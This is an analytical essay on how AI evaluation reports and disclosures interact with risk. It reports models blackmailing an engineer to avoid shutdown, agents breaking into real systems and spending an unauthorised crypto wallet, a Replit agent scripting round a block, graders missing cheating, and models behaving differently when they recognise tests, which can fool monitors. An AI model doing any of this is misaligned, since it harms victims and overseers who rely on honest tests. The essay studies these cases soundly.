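But the effect was fragile. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit cut the model's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%. In conversation it still recited the charter and claimed to prefer following rules, so its stated values did not reliably predict its choices. Descriptions also had less effect when the documents contained no worked examples of the behaviour. System cards contain both descriptions and examples, since they give general rates and narrate particular incidents.

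None of this concerned misbehaviour itself, and the fictional setting is simple. But the results fit those of Hu and colleagues, in that written descriptions have most influence on what post-training leaves unspecified.

### Blackmail by Claude

Anthropic has reported what may be a case of this in its released models. In a test scenario from 2025, a model with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer, as did models from other companies. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*.

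They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that it mostly hadn't. The safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered situations in which the model acts on its own with tools. They attribute the behaviour to Claude treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and falling back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories.

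The researchers have two good pieces of evidence. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved much more when the text called the AI by another name, as if the safety training had attached to the character "Claude" and not to AIs in general. Training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the principles lasted through further training with rewards.

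The company put the conclusion more strongly in public. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a statement that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Their wording is closer to the evidence, because they showed that good stories reduce blackmail, which could be true even if bad stories hadn't caused it. A direct test would be to retrain the model from scratch without the bad stories and see whether the blackmail goes away, but this would be very expensive for a model of this size.

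Anthropic's results look more encouraging than OpenAI's, but the experiments differed in several ways. Anthropic's documents explained an AI's character and its reasons, while OpenAI's described an AI picking one of two actions. Anthropic's later training targeted harmlessness, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, whereas OpenAI's later training was about mathematics and code.

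### Evaluation reports as training text

These experiments don't isolate the effect of evaluation reports. Tice and colleagues mixed imitation papers and news with science fiction, and never trained separate models on each kind of misalignment text. OpenAI reused the documents from Tice and colleagues. Hu and colleagues used invented documents, and Anthropic used documents about good behaviour.

Reports alone are unlikely to have a large effect, because they contain far less text than these experiments used. A 200-page system card contains perhaps 150,000 tokens, so the late dose that raised misalignment in the small models was equal to more than 3,000 system cards. Even the 59 million tokens that produced most of the change in the reward-hacking study equal about 400. News stories and online discussion multiply the text that a report contributes, but they also mix it with everything else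 people write about AI.

A report could still have more influence than its length suggests, because it describes a real model by name. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* mentions an expert who worries more about papers on a specific model than about writing on AI in general, since a later model might identify with the one in the paper. The documents in the reward-hacking study named Claude throughout, which may be part of why they worked. In the cancer-research scenario, however, the name "Claude" was associated with better behaviour.

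Reports also consist largely of reassurances that a model rarely or never did something. These may help less than they should, because models can fail to learn the negations in their training documents, according to work by Mayne and others that Baines and colleagues cite. A model trained on the sentence "we found no evidence of sabotage" might learn mainly to associate Claude with sabotage. Nobody seems to have tested this with real system cards.

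In the missing experiment, researchers would train otherwise identical models on the same incidents, written as evaluation reports for one model, forum posts for another and fiction for a third. They would then put all the models through realistic post-training and give them tasks in which they can act. The test questions would have to be kept out of the training documents, because leaked questions distort the measurement even if the models' behaviour stays the same.

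### The case against silence

Some conclude that people should stop writing about AI misbehaviour. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has heard this about its own scenario and gives several reasons for continuing.

Its main argument is that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, rather than like the hostile AIs of fiction. Where models do misbehave, the AI Futures Project often attributes it to the rewards used in training. It gives the example of a coding agent at the company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone in order to solve a problem. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get round the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit. This behaviour can be explained without stories about evil robots. The blackmail case is the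 best objection to the argument, since it suggests that expectations from pretraining return wherever post-training has a gap, and developers can't foresee every gap. But they can close the gaps they find, as Anthropic did.

The AI Futures Project also calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". This is true of any single text, but the combined effect of many texts can be large, so it is better to judge silence by what it could achieve if everyone joined in. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues gives a rough answer, because it simulates a web on which almost nobody had ever discussed AI. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action on 28% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding 1% of good examples to the ordinary web data lowered the figure to 9%. In this experiment, removing almost all discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices far less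 than adding a modest number of good examples.

The good examples also dealt with danger. In many of them, the AI considers the misaligned action, sees why it would be useful, and decides against it.

Silence would also have drawbacks that the experiments don't measure. Anthropic could have repaired its own safety training without telling anyone about the blackmail, but other companies' models had the same fault, and their developers and customers would have had to discover it for themselves. The AI Futures Project adds that if the effect turns out to be serious, developers can clean their training data, which is more practical than asking everyone to stop discussing a subject.

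*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the reward-hacking study, is more selective. It recommends limiting public discussion of threats that are highly novel, non-obvious or especially catastrophic, and sharing the rest openly. The "drop in the ocean" argument is weakest for novel threats, because the first description of a new kind of misbehaviour may be the only one in the training data. But these are also the threats other developers most need to hear about, since they won't yet be testing for them.

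## Studies of models that recognise they are being tested

To find out whether a model would blackmail someone, testers stage a situation that gives it the chance without putting a real person at risk. If the model notices the staging, it may respond to that instead, which is dependence in measurement. Readers of an evaluation report want to know what the model will do in use, but the report describes what it did under test.

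Evaluation awareness is the most commonly suspected source of error, and it can bias results in either direction. A model may behave better when there are signs that someone is checking, or worse when it treats the victims as imaginary.

### The size of the error

Suppose a model recognises a fraction q of its tests, and misbehaves at rate a in those tests and at rate b in the tests it mistakes for real use. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then qa + (1 − q)b.

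If the model never mistakes real use for a test, it misbehaves in use at the same rate, b, as in tests it doesn't recognise. The measured rate is therefore off by q(a − b), where q is the share of tests the model recognises and a is the rate at which it misbehaves in them. The error is zero if the model recognises no tests or if recognising them doesn't change its behaviour. Evidence that models recognise tests is therefore not enough to show that a report is wrong.

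In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model recognises 800 of them as tests. It misbehaves in 8 of those 800 (1%) and in 12 of the other 200 (6%). The developer reports a misbehaviour rate of 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but users will encounter misbehaviour 6% of the time, three times as often.

Testers who knew q, the share of tests the model recognised, and a, its misbehaviour rate in those tests, could calculate b, its misbehaviour rate in the rest. But the estimate of b becomes less reliable as q rises. If the model recognised 990 of 1,000 tests, the estimate would depend on the remaining ten, and one extra case of misbehaviour among them would change it by ten percentage points. If the model recognised every test, the results would contain no information about b.

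Testers also cannot measure a − b by comparing the tests in which a model mentions being tested with the rest. The most artificial tests are often also the most extreme, and a model might behave differently in an extreme situation whether or not it noticed the test. Researchers have to keep the task the same and vary only whether the model recognises that it is being tested. This is much harder than measuring how well models tell tests from real use, and the evidence on it is weaker.

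### How well models tell tests from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were tests. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the highest score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model works as an agent.

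Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material, including tests from recent system cards. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 transcripts, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest. They also found a flaw in how researchers had been measuring test recognition. Every model they used as a judge rated real conversations written by Claude models as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models. A benchmark that takes its examples of real use from a mixture of models therefore partly measures which model wrote each transcript.

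Asking a model whether it is being tested gives a rough upper limit on how often it would recognise a test unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning included obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it labelled as tests did resemble them, since the users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

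GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested much less often when nobody asked. In the two groups of alignment tests, it stated in its written reasoning that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. On a looser measure, which counted any reasoning about how someone would check or score the work, the rates were 62% and 76%, compared with 0.12% in real use.

The choice between these measures greatly affects the measured rate. With the invented rates from before (1% when the model recognises a test and 6% when it doesn't), the measured rate would be 4.7% if q were 26.8% and 1.1% if q were 98.9%. Neither value of q is obviously right, because the low one misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down and the high one may include recognition that occurs only because someone asked.

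It is also not entirely clear what the models are recognising. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmark questions and fail on free-form text. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) addresses the same problem in more than 30 open models by varying the format (benchmark or casual) separately from the setting (test or real use).

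This doubt matters less to readers of a report than it seems to. If a multiple-choice format makes a model more careful, the score is inaccurate whether or not the cause counts as "awareness". The doubt matters more to people designing the next test, because they might be able to fix a format problem by rewriting the questions.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best experiments use steering, in which researchers find a pattern in a model's internal activity that differs between tests and real use, then strengthen or weaken it while the model works. The task stays the same, so a change in behaviour is evidence about a − b.

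*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a 2025 experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company identified internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fakeness. When Anthropic suppressed the features for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests far less often and misbehaved more. At least some of its good behaviour in the tests had apparently depended on recognising them.

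In other cases recognition makes behaviour worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered several open models towards and away from recognising tests. They report that models which detect a test sometimes try to pass it, and sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests because the consequences seem unreal. An evaluation report on a model that complies more readily when tested would overstate the danger.

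Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when someone was testing it and to leave them out otherwise, so they knew how it should behave outside a test. They showed that steering could make the model write code as it would for a real user, even during a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused this steering method, which needs only 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt introduces a real user and the other an AI evaluator.

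Researchers can also use type hints to check whether a model that recognises a test says so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models in a similar way and then replaced parts of their written reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. Both models still used type hints more often in tests, by 7.0% in one and 65.3% in the smaller one. Because the researchers had trained this habit into the models, the result shows that a model can behave differently in tests without detectably mentioning them, but not how often this happens in models that companies release.

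Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in six ordinary open models. Each model's internal activity distinguished tests from real use better than chance, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test. How test-like a prompt looked in the internal activity hardly predicted whether the response mentioned a test.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, a paper from November 2026, points out that the pattern researchers add or remove in steering experiments may overlap with the pattern that makes a model refuse requests. If so, steering could change refusals directly rather than through the model's recognition of the test. The published results can't distinguish these two explanations. This objection applies less to the type-hint experiments, because adding a type hint has nothing to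 do with refusing.

Studies without steering also disagree. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute on open models, including two versions of OLMo trained on the same data for different lengths of time. The researchers found that newer models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and others. Only five showed a difference of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, depending on whether their outputs seemed to be under observation. The same paper cites Knecht and others, who found that mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour.

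These findings may differ because the kind of test matters. A model that thinks a request is testing its abilities has reason to answer, while a model that suspects a check on its ethics has reason to refuse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates these two beliefs and reports, in its subtitle, that "Capabilities Framing Predicts Compliance". Effects in opposite directions could average out to almost nothing across a set of tests, even though many individual scores were wrong. This is a guess, but it would explain why recognition is easy to demonstrate and its effect is hard to measure. It also means that a developer can't use a value of a − b from someone else's model to correct its own report.

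### What the developers report

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests that gave the model opportunities for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model had often said that it was in a test. The tests were variants of only three scenarios, so the company assumed that the model had recognised them even when it did not say so. In terms of the formula, q was close to 1, and the results gave almost no information about b. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that similarly declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned tests too often.

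The rates in the cards are hard to compare. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. Li and colleagues cite a different figure from the same model's card, a rise from 20% to 80% during training. Presumably the two figures come from different sets of tests, in which case q depends on the tests as well as the model.

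Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) as mentioning tests significantly more than earlier models. Three months later, it found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned them about as often as its predecessors, so the rate has not risen with every release.

Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5.1 recognised tests without saying so. It gave a Claude-based investigator a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, and had it read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the model internally represented the situation as a test without mentioning it, and behaved well. In others, it represented the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Anthropic did not consider these cases signs of serious misalignment. They came mostly from an early snapshot, and the transcripts were selected for being concerning, so they can't be used to estimate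 how often either behaviour happens.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) records how often Beam mentions being tested, and warns that when Beam doesn't mention it, this is not evidence that Beam is unaware of the test. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in tests as on prompts from real use, except in jailbreak tests, where it sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The writers think this may be a good thing. This is reasonable, because a real attacker's prompt would look just as suspicious, so Beam would probably respond to it in the same way.

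In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI leaves readers to adjust for evaluation awareness, which few could do without an estimate of a − b. A more practical approach is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, as Williams and colleagues did. They took about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations from four releases and cut each off after a user's message. A model awaiting release then writes the next response. On all three measures, GPT-5.2 showed signs of thinking it was being tested in these simulations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use.

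Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better on average than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model, although they were better where rates had changed substantially.

The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute the error mainly to technical differences between the simulation and the real product. So a test can give badly wrong results even if the model mistakes it for real use.

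### Tests that enter the training data

A published test can also stop being valid when a later model trains on it, because a model that has seen the answers can reproduce them without recognising that it is being tested.

The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that became a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the request and the old code and writes a change, which hidden tests check. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

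Only one of OpenAI's two reasons concerns publication. The other is that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tests were too narrow, such as one that fails any solution without a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

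Faults like these make models look less capable than they are, and would do so even if the problems had stayed secret. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a model with only the information in the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Models look better on a test when they have seen its problems in training. To check for this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all gave details of some problems that they could only have learned in training. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a problem and its solution from only the problem's reference number.

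The two faults also interact, because a model that has memorised the original solution can supply what an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning cited from memory when it was added to the software. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the set, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). The scores alone don't show how much of that rise came from better programming.

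Publishing the benchmark may not have caused all the exposure, since its problems came from public code that developers train on anyway. But OpenAI warns that benchmarks posted online, and even their solutions, can end up in training data. It recommends password protection and canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. It has also started using problems that experts write privately.

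The mixing formula also applies here, if q is the share of problems a model has seen, a is its success rate on those and b is its success rate on new ones. The error's effect on a safety assessment depends on the test. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is, so its developer may take unnecessary precautions, whereas memorising the approved answers to an honesty test makes a model look safer.

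### Whether this is an ordinary measurement problem

A sceptic could say that this has little to do with Beck. People also behave differently when they know someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect, and patients in a drug trial may report feeling better because they know they are in one. Nobody concludes that knowledge creates their illness. Researchers allow for the effect, and testers of AI models could do the same.

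This is right about the hazard, because the model in the first example misbehaves in 6% of real use whatever rate its report gives, and a better test would find the 6%. The recognition at issue is also the model's, whereas Beck wrote about what societies know.

Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem for AI evaluations than for drug trials. Members of a trial's control group also know that they are in a trial, so the effect of knowing largely cancels out when researchers compare the groups. An evaluation report usually has to estimate how often a model will misbehave, rather than a difference between groups, so the effect does not cancel out.

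Even a comparison between two models can mislead. Suppose an old model and a new one both misbehave in 1% of the tests they recognise and 6% of those they don't, but the old one recognises 20% of tests and the new one 80%. The measured rate falls from 5% to 2%, which looks like an improvement, but users notice no difference.

A new model may have trained on its predecessors' system cards. The November 2026 paper on steering and refusals cites studies in which knowledge about evaluations, or "evaluation meta-knowledge", increased refusals and measured safety. If system cards supply such knowledge, publishing each one could make the next a little less reliable as a measurement of the danger, without changing the danger itself.

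A wrong measurement can still increase the danger, because a developer that measures 2% when the true figure is 6% may release the model with weaker safeguards. A model's mistaken belief can also increase the danger, as when models that had been told they were in a simulation reached real systems.

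## Cases in which a test or a disclosure changed the danger

In 2026, AI models entered a number of computer systems without permission, in several cases during tests of how dangerous the models were. That December, a government warning about weaknesses that AI companies had found in encryption set off one of the largest cryptocurrency sell-offs ever. Real cases like these are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody held everything else constant. But their dates are useful for assessing Beck's claim that risks exist at first only in the knowledge of them, since that is partly a claim about the order of events.

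### Harm that nobody noticed for months

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes the dates below from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

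| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of past evaluation and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff start to verify the flaw and are already strengthening the portal's security |
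| 15 September | Staff confirm that the flaw is real |

The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email. The public learned of it around 24 September, the date of *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

The agent had the data for almost eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach, and for twelve weeks before the agency could have known. Any other intruder who found the flaw could have used it throughout that time, so the portal was unsafe even before anyone recognised the risk in August. Knowledge reduced the danger, which ignorance had prolonged, as it did for the farmers in Beck's book who spread DDT with their bare hands.

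OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, so the harm was probably small. But OpenAI's own agent was responsible, and the company based its finding on a review of old records.

In a smaller case in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip ended up as spam. A detective who believed it would have followed a false lead without knowing that a language model had made it up.

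Delays like these were common. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it, which OpenAI discovered in September.

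The hospital-bed case also shows that a danger can grow when it goes unnoticed. A second AI model graded the agent's work and did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. Developers use such grades to train models. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on another OpenAI incident. Bengio wrote that when a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, it "pays out anyway", and the cheating becomes more likely next time. If Bengio is right, the hazard exists partly because it is not recognised, which is nearly the reverse of Beck's formula.

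The count of 19 is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. They may have misbehaved more in May and June, or OpenAI may have searched those months most thoroughly. The total also depends on who else is looking. According to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026), the research lab Transluce independently found further agent activity on the websites of American federal and state agencies, including a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education site. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI, so some incidents involving companies' agents may be missing from every company's list.

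### Break-ins during safety tests

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test of whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could keep the cooling pumps running. Beck had good reason to think of modern dangers as by-products of science. Some of the AI incidents of 2026 fit that description almost as well, although they were far less serious.

Developers test hacking ability with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information. They often switch off the safeguards against hacking, because they want to find out what the model can do. In four such exercises, all built by the same outside partner, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. In one case,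 Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered the systems of a security company. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems (HCAMag, *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident*). The intruders were OpenAI models undergoing a security test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. These disclosures led Anthropic to start checking its own old tests on 23 July, and within a day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told its partner and the victims on 27 July and published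 *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

OpenAI's announcement therefore helped two organisations find out that someone had broken into their systems. Anthropic might have looked eventually without it, but the April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months by then.

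The danger in these cases came from running tests in a badly sealed environment, not from anyone's knowledge of a risk. A tester who already knew everything about the model would have had no reason to run the test and would have harmed nobody. The cases therefore support Beck's general picture of science producing hazards better than they support his claim about knowledge.

The model's beliefs may have contributed. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real systems because it took them for part of the exercise, and that this made the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment.) In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation and wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own account to make such strong claims about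 what Claude believed.

The main evidence came from re-running Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Recognising a real target did not reliably stop the other models either. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most re-runs.

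The revised explanation affects the remedy, as it did with Beck's dying forests. The developer has to seal the test environment if the fault lies there, and also has to change the training if the fault lies in the model.

Better-sealed environments would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the British AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The institute reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions during the test. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests. The institute said unclear instructions were a possible cause, because nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's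 *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

It is tempting to calculate a rate from Anthropic's figures, but they give three very different answers:

- Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. Most of those runs had nothing to do with hacking, so the model had little opportunity to do anything of the kind.
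- The July review covered about 141,000 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them involved break-ins. This is closer to a meaningful rate, but the review had missed a set of transcripts, and one of those contained the fourth incident, from January.
- In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

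None of these figures measures how often Claude would do such things for ordinary users. Anthropic considers that unlikely, since users rarely tell Claude to conduct a cyberattack and released models have safeguards. Evaluation awareness also weakens the figures from simulations, as it does all staged tests. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Even the large search relied partly on Claude to review the transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

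Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if it had isolated the environments as intended. That is plausible for these particular victims, but the models would still have had the same tendencies, and the company admits that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The accidents revealed something that tests that were properly isolated had missed, since a well-sealed simulation can't show what a model would do to a real company.

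### Information hazards

In all these cases, the harm came first and knowledge helped to limit it. But sometimes knowledge causes the harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) used the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished many types, three of which are useful here.

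- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. The thought that nuclear fission might make a bomb was enough to start people working on one.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something already available. An attacker who could look into ten thousand public facts learns which one is worth the effort.

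An evaluation report can contain all three. It might give the exact wording of a jailbreak, mention that a certain kind of attack is possible, or rank a model's weaknesses by severity. Removing the details deals only with the data hazard.

Bostrom's concept is narrower than Beck's in one way, because it covers only true information. A false rumour can cause a bank run, but it isn't an information hazard in his sense. Bostrom's concept also doesn't imply that a danger exists only if people know about it. The virus could infect people before anyone had sequenced it, and publishing the sequence adds the danger that somebody will build it.

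### The encryption warning of December 2026

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and related methods prove who sent a message or authorised a payment. Many of these methods rely on mathematical problems thought to take too long to solve. Since a large quantum computer could solve some of them, the US standards agency NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

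On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum methods. It said that recent discoveries by AI companies, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

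Three days later, Anthropic (2026) gave a partial explanation in a joint statement with OpenAI. It confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

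People talked about "the encryption threat" as one thing, but it had three parts, and each of them depends on knowledge differently.

The companies wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", which is true of any mathematical fact. The models discovered these weaknesses but did not change them, so the weaknesses themselves are a pure case of dependence for detection.

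A mathematical weakness can't hurt anybody until someone knows about it and uses it, whereas lead poisons a child whether or not anyone has heard of lead. The weakness comes closer than any other hazard in this field to existing only in knowledge. But Beck wrote about what a society recognises, and the attacker's knowledge matters most here. An intelligence agency that found the flaw years ago and kept quiet could have been reading other people's messages ever since, while the public recognised no risk.

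Defenders' knowledge, by contrast, can reduce the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, having previously expected the move to take several more years. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and the two labs, urged other organisations to switch as soon as possible. If those organisations switch, the flaw will be less dangerous, although it will still exist.

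Switching to a stronger encryption system can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it when they can. A diplomat who sent a secret in 2024 using one of the weak systems can do nothing to protect it if the method for breaking that system gets out. The danger to that message therefore depends entirely on who learns the method, which is a strong argument for withholding it.

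Withholding the method removes the data hazard but leaves an idea hazard, since every other laboratory learns from the announcement that models can find such weaknesses and that looking for them is worthwhile. The companies answer that American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and that early discovery gives defenders time. This argument is sound if rivals are close behind, but if they were years away, the announcement may have helped them catch up sooner. Outsiders cannot tell how close rivals are, and the companies may not know either. It is also unclear how practical the attacks are at present. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat but that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

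Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post from July, describes the usual checks. The discoverers of a complete attack can release the code so that anyone can confirm it recovers keys. A subtler improvement needs expert scrutiny, even when it comes with a computer-checked proof. In December, outsiders could neither run the code nor scrutinise the work, although British cybersecurity officials confirmed that the discovery existed and saw no immediate threat. The companies consulted the US government closely "on what to disclose and when", so a small group decided what counted as proof and who got to see it, an arrangement that fits Beck's term "relations of definition".

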